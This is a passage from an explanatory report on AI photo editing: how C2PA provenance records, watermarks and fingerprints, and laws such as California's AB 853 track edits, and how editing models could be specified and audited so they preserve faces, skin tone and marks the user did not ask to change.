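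On paper, the C2PA standard can distinguish editorial changes, which alter the intent or meaning of the content, from non-editorial ones. Its list of actions defines c2pa.enhanced as covering non-editorial improvements such as noise reduction and sharpening, and c2pa.edited as a general name for editorial changes. Another label, c2pa.filtered, covers filters and styles that change how the content looks.

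In practice, the company that makes an edit also chooses the name it is recorded under. YouTube could have recorded its denoising of Shorts as c2pa.enhanced, and a viewer who read that entry would have had no reason to suspect that the edit made Rick Beato look as if he were wearing makeup, as he complained.

None of the predefined actions refers to a person's face, skin or body. In version 2.2, the name "beauty-filter" appears only in a sample record, as a fictional company's private action. Any company may invent such names, and other companies' software can display them without being able to interpret them. A tool could instead record c2pa.edited, mark the face as the edited region and add the description "jaw narrowed", but the standard also allows it to record c2pa.edited alone.

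C2PA's explainer is too optimistic in suggesting that companies could easily comply with a hypothetical law on retouched bodies, much like Norway's, by letting their editing software record each action. That works only if the software records changes to bodies as such. To check adverts automatically, a regulator would first have to get the industry to agree on an action name for those changes.

Even with an agreed name, an entry describes the operation and not its effect. If a denoiser removes the councillor's freckles, c2pa.enhanced is an accurate name for what the software did, but to record the loss of the freckles, the software would have to compare her face before and after. Records can include a small thumbnail of each earlier version, which would let viewers notice larger edits, such as the removal of a litter bin, but probably not the missing freckles.

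The source types are also coarse. The same value, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, covers both removing a speck of dust with a generative tool and replacing somebody's head. A platform that bases its label on this value alone will label both edits the same way, repeating Meta's mistake with "Made with AI".

C2PA's own documents sometimes misapply the values, though the mistakes are easy to correct. According to the white paper, trainedAlgorithmicMedia is only for content that a model created entirely, without existing media as its main input. Yet the paper's sample record for an existing picture enhanced by AI uses that value, and an app that took it literally would report that AI had made the whole picture. C2PA's implementation guidance misspells the composite value with an extra "d". Developers do copy examples, and anyone who copied this one would write a term that other software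 doesn't recognise.

C2PA records edits without judging them. Its principles rule out value judgments about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and a successful check shows only that the record is well formed, belongs to the file and has not been tampered with. This seems right for a standard that has to serve both newsrooms and wedding photographers, but it also means that a false record can pass the check. The standard also lets a signer include "gathered assertions", which the signer does not take responsibility for. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* gives information typed in by a person as an example. Since version 2.3, actions can be gathered too, so an app that shows an edit history should make clear which entries the signer takes responsibility for.

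### Reconnecting a picture with a lost record

A publisher can keep a copy of the manifests in an online repository in case a platform strips the record, and use what C2PA calls a soft binding to find them again. Unlike a hash, a soft binding is supposed to survive resizing and compression.

One kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that encodes an identification number. Software reads the number from the picture and looks up the matching record. The other kind is a fingerprint, which is calculated from the picture and adds nothing to it. A very simple fingerprint could be made like this:

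1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.
3. Treat two pictures as a match if their 64 digits differ in only a few places.

The platform's smaller copy of the playground photo would have almost the same 64 digits as the newspaper's version, so a search would find the record. But the litter bin overlaps only six of the 64 squares, so the version with the bin would probably match too. Smoothing the councillor's face might not change any digits. Real fingerprints are more elaborate, but if they still match after the changes that platforms routinely make, they also match after small edits that matter.

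A recovered record may therefore describe a different version of the picture from the one on the screen. Its hash normally won't match the copy, and C2PA tells developers to expect this. When a record is found by fingerprint, C2PA recommends showing the result to a person who can compare the pictures. That person would notice a different playground but could easily miss a small change to a face.

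Soft bindings can also fail. Two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, by chance or because an attacker designed one to match the other. Someone can copy a watermark from a genuine photo into a fake one, so C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint alongside the watermark and checking both. Heavy editing can destroy a watermark. There is no central repository, so the software has to know which company's watermark to look for and where to send the number.

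They are still useful against the reuse of old footage. C2PA's guidance gives the example of a man who takes a citizen journalist's video of unrest, replaces her record with his own and presents the video as recent. A news producer looks up the video's soft binding and finds her record, timestamped years before his. Because a video can't be newer than a signed record of it, the producer can tell that the footage is old without deciding which person is more honest.

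### Who writes records and who keeps them

In July 2026, C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reported more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, and TikTok joined the steering committee the same month. But membership figures don't show how many pictures have a provenance record when people see them.

A growing number of cameras and phones attach C2PA records to their pictures. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023, and Sony and Nikon later added signing to some professional models. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in early 2025, attach records to pictures edited with the phones' AI tools. Google's Pixel 10, released later that year, signs every JPEG taken with its own camera app, so unedited photos get a record too. Adobe's Photoshop and Lightroom can add the edits made in them to a picture's record.

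According to C2PA's guidance, social media services often remove or corrupt C2PA records when they make smaller copies of a picture. Many services have long deleted metadata to save space and to avoid revealing where a user took a photo, and this can delete the C2PA record too.

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on 516 AI-generated posts it had made on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms had correctly labelled about 30 per cent of them.

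Both tests used AI-generated content and mainly measured labels, so they are indirect evidence about whether an edited photo keeps its edit history. A platform could read a record, show a label and then delete the record. But photos with a minor AI edit are unlikely to fare better than fully AI-generated videos, which the platforms had publicly promised to label.

The obstacle isn't mainly technical. In February 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers images for many websites, added a setting that keeps a picture's Content Credentials and signs the change when Cloudflare resizes it. The platform in the playground example would need to do the same. Signing takes some computing power and makes files larger, which adds up over billions of pictures, but a platform could start with files that already have a record.

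### When a trusted camera signs something false

In August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera through a software update. Within weeks a photographer found a flaw that let the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The resulting file had a genuine Nikon signature, so an ordinary check would have accepted it. In September Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

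The cryptography worked as designed, and the signature correctly showed that a Nikon camera had signed the file. But the camera had recorded the wrong origin for the picture. C2PA's guidance warns that an attacker who steals a signing key or misuses a signing service can also produce valid records of a false history.

Revocation also took the benefit of the feature away from anyone who had used it honestly, because nothing in the signature separated their pictures from forged ones. C2PA normally lets a record remain valid after its certificate stops being valid, if an independent timestamp shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. This works well for an expired certificate, but it doesn't help when the flaw already existed at the time of signing, since a forged picture would have an equally valid timestamp.

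Camera signatures are still useful despite this case. Someone found the flaw quickly, and Nikon acted on it. But a court or newsroom should treat a signature as one piece of evidence. When a lot depends on whether a picture is authentic, it should also ask for the original file and other pictures from the same scene.

### California's duties on large platforms

A California law signed in October 2025, AB 853, is the most direct attempt so far to stop platforms from discarding records. The EU, by contrast, only encourages platforms to preserve markings. From 1 January 2027 the California law applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must:

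- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard
- tell users when such data reliably shows that a camera captured the content or that generative AI made or substantially altered it
- let users inspect the data, on the platform, through a link or by downloading a copy that includes it
- not knowingly strip the data or its signature, as far as that is technically feasible.

The California law doesn't name C2PA, but the C2PA standard is the obvious candidate for complying with it. From 2028, the law also requires camera and phone makers to give new devices sold in the state an option to embed provenance data, turned on by default.

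The rule against stripping provenance records is hard to apply. If a platform resizes a picture and leaves the old record attached, the data remains but the hard binding breaks, so viewers get an error. To keep the history usable, the platform has to either sign a new manifest that lists the uploaded file as an ingredient or offer the untouched upload for download. Platforms may also use the phrase "technically feasible" as an excuse for stripping records, although Cloudflare's setting makes that excuse less convincing for still images.

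These duties apply to records that arrive with an upload. A platform doesn't have to add an entry for ordinary smoothing it does itself, or create a record for a photo that arrives without one. So the law would preserve the first three steps of the playground photo's history, but not necessarily the fourth.

### The privacy objection

A detailed history can expose people who have done nothing wrong. It may show when and where someone took a photo and with which device. A thumbnail of an earlier version can show a person somebody cropped out. If a woman softens a scar in her profile picture, a description of that edit reveals the scar to strangers. A record of the device or location could endanger someone who films police violence.

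C2PA replies that the system is optional and a record need not name anyone. Google's Pixel 10 signs each photo with a different key, so nobody can use the signatures to link one person's pictures. A later signer can redact an assertion, such as the location or a thumbnail. C2PA's guidance suggests keeping a detailed record for internal use and publishing a redacted one. Similarly, the data that California's law requires platforms to disclose excludes anything that could reasonably be associated with a particular user.

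The standard limits redaction, partly for good reasons. The new record must state that an assertion was removed and what type it was. Nobody may redact the list of actions, because a forger could then erase the edit that mattered. So the woman with the scar can't remove that one entry and keep the rest. To hide it, she has to publish the photo without its history, which may itself look suspicious to people who expect one.

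Editing tools can avoid most of this problem by choosing carefully where they record details. An action's description is part of the list that nobody may redact, but a prompt goes into a separate assertion that a later signer can remove. A tool could write "facial feature changed" in the description, which is enough to warn a viewer, without using the word "scar". It should usually leave the prompt out of the public record.

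The white paper warns that prompts may contain personal information, and advises tool makers to get consent from the person who wrote the prompt. But a prompt like "remove the scar from my sister's cheek" contains sensitive information about the sister, who didn't write the prompt.

Soft bindings, such as watermarks or fingerprints, can undo a redaction. If the repository still holds the earlier manifest, they may let strangers trace the redacted photo back to the full record. C2PA's guidance recommends warning creators about this and letting them redact or delete what the repository holds. A person who appears in the photo but didn't create it would have to know the record exists and ask the creator to redact or delete it.

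## Writing rules for an editing model

A provenance record can show that a tool altered somebody's eyelids, but only after the fact. To prevent the change, the tool's maker needs a specification, a written statement of what the model should do, precise enough to test against. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

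### The least-change rule

The obvious rule for an editing tool is to preserve whatever the user didn't ask to change. Taken literally, this is too strict. Someone who asks for a dog on the lawn hasn't asked for a shadow on the grass, but without one the dog will look pasted on. A workable version sorts every change into three groups:

1. The requested change, which here is the dog.
2. Its necessary side effects, meaning the differences in light and visibility that it would have caused if it had been real when the camera took the picture. The dog hides some grass, casts a shadow and appears in the glass of the patio door.
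3. Everything else, which should stay as it was in the uploaded file.

Limiting the rule to light and visibility matters because a looser rule about what "would have happened" could excuse the new smile and teeth Smith complained about. She might well have smiled more broadly if a real dog had sat down beside her.

Some requests affect every pixel, so the rule has to protect properties of the scene as well as regions of the picture.

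| Request | Necessary side effects | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the litter bin | Its shadow goes and background fills the gap | The people, the playground and all other shadows |
| Make it evening | Light and colour change everywhere | Face shapes, freckles, and how dark each person's skin is compared with other things in the same light |
| Remove my glasses | Reflections and the frame's shadow go | Eye colour, eyelids and eyebrows |
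| Turn my head towards the camera | Hidden parts of the face come into view | Face shape, scars and hairstyle |

To test the rule, a reviewer marks where the requested change and its side effects may appear, and software measures the differences everywhere else. Researchers already use this kind of score. *I2E* (2026) measures how similar the unedited regions look before and after the edit, and *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) scores the objects and background that the instruction didn't target.

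An average over a large area can hide a serious change. Suppose an editor erases a mole that covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 12-megapixel photo and is 60 brightness levels darker than the skin around it. The average difference is 400 × 60 ÷ 12,000,000, or 0.002 levels, over the whole picture, but 60 levels over the patch where the mole was. A specification should therefore limit the change in the most altered patch as well as the average change.

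It should also define "the original" for a series of edits. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) scores single edits on 16 dimensions and repeated edits on seven, including consistency. If a tool compares each result only with the previous one, a face can get one level lighter with each edit and pass every check, yet be ten levels lighter after ten edits. The tool should compare each result with the uploaded file, allowing for the changes the user has requested since.

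### Keeping the original pixels

The surest way to preserve part of a picture is to throw away the model's version of it. Ilyosbekov's blending formula for the jaw edits did this. Engineers call the method masked compositing, and write the weight as a mask, M:

output = M × edited + (1 − M) × original

M is 1 inside the edited region and 0 outside it. Outside the region, the formula becomes 0 × edited + 1 × original, so every pixel keeps its original value even if the model lightened the skin or added a facial feature there.

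The guarantee holds only if the tool lines up the two versions exactly and works at the photo's full resolution. Saving the result as a new JPEG also changes many pixels slightly. A tool that lets users draw a mask doesn't necessarily use it to composite the result. In 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation described the mask for its GPT Image model as guidance whose exact shape the model might not follow.

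Compositing works well for the dog if the mask includes the places where its shadow and reflection belong. If the mask only follows the dog's outline, the formula restores the sunlit grass where the shadow should be, and the dog has no shadow.

It is no help with evening light, since M has to be 1 everywhere and the output is simply the edited picture. A partial remedy is to take the light from the edited version and the fine detail from the original:

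output = original × (blurred edited ÷ blurred original)

If a cheek has a brightness of 200 and a freckle on it has a brightness of 180, and the evening version is half as bright, the output is about 100 for the cheek and 90 for the freckle, so the freckle stays 10 per cent darker than the skin around it. But if the model also lightened the whole cheek, the blur won't remove the lightening, so this method can keep every freckle and still get the skin tone wrong.

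Compositing does not work when an edit moves the camera. If the user asks for the view from a step to the left, each position in the frame shows a different part of the scene, so pasting back original pixels would combine two viewpoints in one picture.

The most common failure is probably an unwanted change to a face inside the mask. For example, removing glasses requires a mask over the eyes, and the formula allows any change there, including different eyelids.

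### Preservation learned in training

In these cases the model itself has to preserve the parts of the photo that shouldn't change. Developers usually train instruction-based editors on examples with a photo, an instruction and the correct result. The model learns to copy those parts only if they are unchanged in the example results.

It is difficult to train a model both to make the requested edit and to preserve the rest of the picture. If a model is asked to edit a scar that fills 0.1 per cent of a photo and returns the photo untouched, it gets 99.9 per cent of the pixels right but fails at the task. The training of UniWorld-V1, a 2025 model, gives more weight to edited pixels when the edited area is small. But if the edit gets too much weight, training does little to make the model copy the rest accurately.

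*VeloEdit* (2026) traces drift outside the edited region to reconstruction errors that build up as the model turns noise into a picture. Its method works during editing and needs no retraining. At each step, it compares the direction that would restore the original with the direction that leads to the edit. It uses the restoring direction where the two are close and applies the edit at an adjustable strength where they differ. This improved consistency in two editors from 2025, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, with almost no extra computation. The method seems well suited to slight drift, such as skin that comes out a shade lighter, but it could easily treat a large unrequested change as part of the edit.

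*Rethinking Where to Edit* also locates the edit region automatically, but its method varies by task. For a change of colour or material, it uses only the model's internal representation of the source photo, since the object is already there. For most other tasks, it also uses the representation of the new picture. With Qwen-Image-Edit, this raised the consistency score by 5.27 points for untargeted objects and 3.18 points for the background.

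Many editors could still improve a lot. *MCIE* (2026) shows an earlier editor altering buildings across the whole image when asked for sunny weather. *GEditBench v2* (2026) introduces a model that judges which of two edits better preserves what should stay the same, and its researchers plan to use the judge as a reward in training. That could help, but it carries the same risk as training the upscaler that learned to score well on MUSIQ. An editor trained this way will learn to avoid the changes that the judge detects, and the judge may not detect a missing mole.

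Compositing also guarantees that the areas outside an edit stay the same, while learned preservation only makes this likely. If an editor leaves the face unchanged in 98 per cent of edits, the chance that it changes the face at least once in four edits is about 8 per cent. A specification should therefore require compositing whenever the tool can confine the change to a region, and limit measured drift in all other edits.

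### What developers have published

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announced that the company had reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The Model Spec's principle on side effects comes close to a least-change rule. OpenAI added it in September 2025 for agents that act in the world, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to "narrowly tailor actions to meet the established objective" and to favour steps that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users or anyone else. The examples include sending emails and deleting files, but the principle applies equally to photo edits such as whitening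 teeth.

The same version describes image generation as a tool that the assistant can call. The assistant could therefore follow the principle perfectly, pass on the request "add a dog and change nothing else", and still get back a picture in which someone's teeth have changed. To catch such side effects, it would also have to compare the result with the original before showing it to the user.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the October 2026 version moved this principle from root level, where nobody can override it, to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it seems reasonable for photo editing, since a user may want to leave the editing choices to the tool. In the 2025 version, however, developers who build apps on OpenAI's models could also override user-level defaults, and their instructions outranked the user's. Mowshowitz says the order of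 authority is essentially unchanged. If so, a dating app could instruct the model to beautify every portrait, and the person in the portrait might never see the instruction.

OpenAI's documents about its image models mostly cover images that should not be made at all. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests in nine categories, such as sexual content, violence and politics, using prompts designed to produce images that break the rules. The safeguards let through a forbidden image for 1.09 per cent of prompts with one version of the model and 1.41 per cent with the other, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant.

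The system card treats real people's appearance mainly as a deepfake problem. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" share a miscellaneous category with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. On disclosure, OpenAI commits to C2PA metadata and adds SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. Smith's request for a dog would have passed every safety check in the card. The card says users can change a picture's setting or style "while retaining more of the details", but it reports no test of how often an ordinary edit changes something the user didn't mention.

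Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, relies more on judgment and character than on fixed rules. Claude is meant to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which sums up the least-change rule well. If a user asks for a dog to be added to a photo, leaving out the dog's shadow would be too literal, and changing someone's teeth as well would be too liberal. Claude had no image-editing feature when the Guardian tested it, so the principle had little practical effect on photos.

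Other companies' usage policies also address real people and disclosure. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars impersonating someone without disclosure in order to deceive. xAI's acceptable use policy forbids pornographic depictions of real people and violations of their privacy or publicity rights. Adobe's guidelines for its generative features tell users to respect other people's rights, and Adobe attaches Content Credentials to some of the results. Meta requires users to label realistic video and audio that they have digitally altered, but not still photos. Smith broke none of these rules, which govern what users do with a tool, not what the tool does to a picture unasked.

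### Five requests

To follow even a precise least-change rule, a tool must know what the user asked for. When a request is vague, the tool can act on its best guess, ask a question, offer several versions, add a notice of what it changed or guessed, or refuse. The table gives a reasonable choice for each of five requests.

| Request | Act at once? | Ask? | Offer versions? | Add a notice? | Refuse? | Deciding value |
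|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make this photo better" | Yes, on light, colour and framing | No | If the first result disappoints | No | No | The user's likely intent |
| "Make me look professional" | Yes, on clothes and background | No | Yes | Brief | No | The user's identity |
| "Restore my grandmother's photo" | Yes, on scratches and fading | For other photos, if her face is badly damaged | Yes, with and without guesswork | Yes | No | Honesty |
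| "Remove my scar" | Yes | No | No | No | No | Control over one's own appearance |
| "Remove her scar" | Only if the context shows she wants it | Otherwise, yes | No | Doesn't help her | If she hasn't agreed | Consideration for the person shown |

A user who says **"Make this photo better"** may not know the answer to "better in what way?" The 2025 Model Spec tells the model to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. The average person with a dim, crooked photo wants it brighter and straight. Some would also like smoother skin, but the model shouldn't smooth it unless asked, because a wrong guess about a face does more harm than a wrong guess about the horizon, and people can easily ask for more.

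**"Make me look professional."** This request is risky because the model can change the person to fit a stereotype of a professional. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, instructions that named an occupation often led to lighter skin, and most of the headshot services in the Berkeley test removed women's hijabs. The tool should change the jacket and background but keep the face, hair and religious dress. If it offers several versions, they should differ in formality, such as a suit or an open collar, and never in skin tone or face shape. Since the user may post the picture on a job site, the tool should include a short notice that the jacket is invented.

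**"Restore my grandmother's photo."** Rebuilding a face from a few grey patches takes far more guesswork than repairing a scratch across a plain wall. The family may be unable to tell whether the rebuilt face is accurate, particularly if nobody alive remembers her at that age. The tool should return one version with only the damage repaired and another with the missing parts filled in, and say which parts it guessed. A question is worth asking if the answer could improve the restoration. For example, the tool could ask whether the family has other photos of her, since an album of photos of the same person brought restored faces closer to the truth in the video experiment by Du and colleagues.

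When a user says "Remove my scar," the tool should treat this like any other retouching request and not ask "Are you sure?" If the scar is evidence of an assault, the user is more likely to know that than the tool. The least-change rule still applies, so the tool should leave the mole next to the scar.

When a user uploads a photo of a woman and writes "Remove her scar," the model should first ask, "Has she asked for this?" *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that "care" in the new Spec includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which here includes the woman, although she isn't part of the conversation. The user could be her brother or a classmate mocking her. Making the edit at once would help either of them, refusing would fail the brother, and a notice to the user wouldn't reach her. The classmate could lie in reply,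 but asking is the remaining option. The question would be excessive for a crumb on her chin, which she would almost certainly want removed.

Requests can also contradict themselves. If someone writes "make me look twenty years younger but don't change my face", no edit satisfies both halves. The tool can change the hair, clothes and lighting, and explain that it left the face alone because the user asked it to. Changing the face would override the only explicit limit the user set. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, similarly warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

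### Objections to a least-change default

With a least-change default, users can still get flattering results by asking for them, and "make me look good" counts as asking. Many people like such results, and a company whose tool leaves their skin alone may lose them to one whose tool smooths it. Tinder could point to the 90 per cent of users who kept their enhanced photos. But users can correct a missing improvement more easily than an unwanted change. If they wanted smoother skin, they can see that it isn't smoother and ask again, but they may not notice that their eyelids changed slightly, and so can't ask for the old ones back. This argument is weaker for people who would enjoy an improvement but never think to request it, though a visible "retouch" button would serve most of them.

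It is also true that questions annoy people. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns that too many requests for confirmation can teach users to approve everything automatically. A simple calculation shows when a question is worth it. If p is the chance that the tool's best guess is wrong, c the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of a question, the tool should ask when

p × c > q

If answering a question takes 10 seconds and redoing a bad edit takes 30, asking saves time only when the model's guess would be wrong more than a third of the time. For "make this photo better", the guess probably won't be wrong that often. For "remove her scar", a wrong guess can also harm someone who can't redo the edit, so even a fairly small chance of one justifies asking.

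The most serious objection to lists of protected features is that no company will ever finish one. A company might tell its model to preserve face shape, skin tone, scars and birthmarks, but leave out the bindi, a mark many Hindu women wear on the forehead, which retouching software could easily misclassify as a blemish. Even a list that includes tattoos may not convey that a Māori facial tattoo can record a person's ancestry.

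The least-change rule mostly avoids the problem because it protects everything the user didn't mention, so the model can leave a mark alone without knowing what it means. But a vague request such as "Clean up my skin" could still lead the tool to remove the bindi if it treats every unusual colour as dirt. A list of examples can prompt caution in such cases, provided that the specification says the list is incomplete and tells the model to leave alone any mark it can't identify.

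### Rules for automatic processing

When a platform processes an upload automatically, the uploader hasn't requested an edit, so the first two groups of permitted changes are empty. A strict reading of the least-change rule then allows only what delivery requires, such as resizing and compression. That is the right result unless the uploader has validly consented to more, in which case a fixed, published description of the enhancement has to take the place of the request.

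Tools that follow instructions and automatic processes should also handle uncertainty differently. A tool asked to "make this photo better" has to do something, and can show the user a modest edit. An automatic process can't ask the user whether the grain in a video is deliberate, so it should leave the file alone if it can't tell.

The limits can also be much tighter for enhancement. An instructed editor has to be able to turn a lawn into a dog, but enhancement never needs a change that large, so a platform can cap how much any pixel changes. A cap of 8 brightness levels would keep a mole 60 levels darker than the cheek clearly visible. It would still let a freckle 10 levels darker almost disappear, so faces need a second limit, such as requiring every mark to keep at least three quarters of its contrast. A denoiser that obeys this limit will leave some noise on people's skin, but that is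 better than removing their freckles.

If a platform processes ten million uploads a day and visibly alters a face in one of every 100,000, it changes how 100 people a day look without their asking. The specification should therefore also cap the number of such cases, and high average quality shouldn't excuse exceeding the cap.

Some tools combine instructed and automatic editing. Suppose an app adds a hidden instruction, "smooth the skin in every portrait", to whatever its users type. The model is following an instruction, but for a user who asked only for better lighting, the smoothing is automatic. The stricter rules should apply to it, and if the user writes "don't touch my face", that should override the app's instruction. On this point, an editing specification should not follow an order of authority that puts developers above users.

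## Auditing editing tools and platforms

A specification for an editing tool is of little use until someone checks the tool against it. An audit is a planned test of whether a system meets its specification, complies with the law or does what its maker claims. Auditing a model is simpler than auditing a platform, because the auditor chooses both the photo and the request and sees the result directly. On a platform, the auditor controls only the upload and has to work out which changes come from ordinary compression.

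### Auditing a model

An audit of an editing model could run like this:

1. Recruit a few hundred people who agree to have their portraits edited. They should vary in age and skin tone, and many should have scars, birthmarks, freckles or religious dress. Their consent has to cover sending the pictures to the company that runs the model.
2. Write ordinary requests, such as "add a dog" or "make it evening", and list the changes that the least-change rule permits for each. Include "return this photo unchanged", which shows what the tool does to a picture when it should do nothing.
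3. Fix the model version, resolution and quality setting, start a new session for each request, and write down in advance what counts as a failure.
4. Run each request several times, because the same request can give different results.
5. Score whether the editor did what the user asked and, separately, what else it changed.

Several public benchmarks already keep these two scores separate. *GEditBench v2* tested 16 editing tools on 1,200 requests of 23 kinds in March 2026. AI models compared the results in pairs, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

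| Editor | Following the instruction | Preserving the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 846 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,108 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,109 |

GPT Image 1.5 was the best of the 16 editors at following instructions but the second worst at preservation. Nano Banana Pro scored 262 Elo points higher on preservation, which means the judge would prefer its preservation in about 82 per cent of comparisons. GLM-Image ranked first for preservation and last for following instructions because it often barely changed the picture. Elo ratings only rank editors against each other. Even the best editor might alter a face in one photo in ten, so an audit also needs failure rates.

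Other benchmarks differ mainly in where they measure damage. *Agent Banana* (2026), which tests several edits in a row, points out that measures applied to the whole picture penalise valid edits as much as unwanted ones. In PIE-Bench, which *SR-Edit* (2026) uses, people have marked the regions that should stay the same. Software measures pixel error and perceptual distance only in those regions, while some of the other scores cover the whole picture. *FED-Bench* (2026), which covers changes of facial expression, has a fidelity score that combines face similarity, pixel changes outside the face and general picture quality. An editor that erased a scar from someone's cheek could still do well on all three measures.

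### What each measure can miss

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | Averages the change outside the permitted area | Anything inside that area, and small changes that the average dilutes |
| Perceptual distance | Compares patterns that a neural network finds in both pictures, so a slight shift matters less | Small details by which people recognise someone |
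| Face similarity | Turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists | Scars, moles and modest changes to a nose |
| Skin-tone angle | Combines the skin's lightness and yellowness | Redness |
| Feature checks | Measure a scar's contrast with the skin around it, or read a sign before and after | Features that nobody marked in advance |
| Human comparison | People look at the original and the edit | Changes that only friends or family would notice |

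Face similarity needs the most care, because it looks like a direct test of identity. A recognition network such as ArcFace turns a face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Identical embeddings score 1, and those of unrelated people usually score near 0. Ilyosbekov used 0.6 as a rough reference line, and *Envisage* (2026), which previews nose surgery, requires more than 0.65. But *Envisage* reports that real patients' faces scored 0.71 when compared before and after surgery. An editing tool could therefore reshape a nose as much as surgery does and still pass.

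Removing a scar affects the score even less. In *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) erased only the skin mark from photos of three people who each have an identical twin and a visible mark. The distance between the embeddings before and after was close to zero. If d is the distance between two embeddings of length 1, their cosine similarity is 1 − d²/2, so even a distance of 0.1 would give 0.995. A photo edited this way therefore passes any similarity threshold in use.

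ArcFace shrinks faces to 112 by 112 pixels, but these marks were still visible at that size. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to ignore marks because half its training pictures were mirrored, so a mark could appear on either cheek. Retraining it without mirroring didn't help. Their other explanation is that identical twins are so rare in the training data that the network can usually tell people apart without skin marks. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 people distinguished twins with 93 per cent accuracy, and cited moles, scars or freckles for over 40 per cent of the pairs they got right.

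Thresholds designed for matching different photos of a person are also too lenient for comparing two versions of the same photo. If an editor adds a dog and leaves the face alone, the face similarity score should be almost 1, so a score of 0.8 suggests the face changed. Ren and colleagues at Phota Labs compared edited faces with other photos of the same people and reported the share of results that passed at many thresholds. The editors' pass rates were similar at lenient thresholds and differed most above 0.6. An audit should also test several edits in a row, since GPT Image 2's average similarity in their test fell from 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits.

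For skin tone, a common measure is the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b)

L is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 and b is yellowness. If b is 18 and an editor raises L from 50 to 56, the angle rises from 0 to 18 degrees, which moves the skin from the category usually called brown to the one called tan. The formula leaves out redness, so it could miss much of what happened to Rhiannon Morgan's skin in the newsletter. It can't distinguish lighter skin from brighter light, so auditors should also measure a grey card or a plain wall in the same picture.

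Scars and text need separate checks. Before the audit, someone labels every scar, mole and line of writing in the originals. Software then measures whether each scar or mole has kept enough contrast and whether the writing still has the same characters. Labeling is tedious, but this is the only automatic measure in the table that would reliably catch a missing scar.

People who compare tools' outputs should not know which tool made each one. For its evaluation, *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) showed annotators several models' outputs together, in random order and without the models' names. An audit could also include pairs of identical pictures, to measure how often people report changes that aren't there, and ask the person in each portrait to judge the edit too.

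### Can AI models do the judging?

Human comparison is expensive, so benchmarks increasingly use AI models as judges. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (October 2026), Huang, Song and Chen tested five such judges on 1,196 edits. They added 13 cues irrelevant to how well an editor had carried out a request, such as a watermark, a black border or a note that earlier reviewers had liked the result. They then checked whether these cues changed the verdicts more than showing a judge the same material twice did.

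Swapping the order of two pictures gives the clearest evidence of bias, because it changes neither picture. Qwen 3.5 reversed its preference in 60.9 per cent of pairs when the order was swapped, compared with 10.5 per cent when the same order was repeated. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept its preference in 90 per cent of swapped pairs, but it was the least consistent of the five judges when scoring single pictures. The invented praise attributed to earlier reviewers raised every judge's average scores, by 0.2 to 0.7 points out of ten.

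Another result is less convincing evidence of bias. When the researchers added a small sticker outside the edited area, scores for preserving detail fell by 0.5 to 1.7 points. They treat the sticker as a distraction because the requested edit was intact, but a judge auditing unrequested changes should mark it down. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more human ratings to separate bias from such fair penalties.

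AI judges are still useful for sorting thousands of edits if auditors show them every pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. Auditors should also plant known faults to test the judges. In a side test, GPT-4o mini detected most of the edits that researchers had blurred but hardly any that they had completely undone. *I2I-Bench* (2025) warns that a model may mistake a different person in the same clothes for the same subject, so auditors should include swapped faces among the planted faults.

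### When the edit changes the patient

*When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a realistic, successful AI edit can still lose the person's identity. The study used 43,165 retinal scans, which show the layers at the back of the eye, from 6,157 eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The edits were meant to show what an eye would look like at a different stage of the disease.

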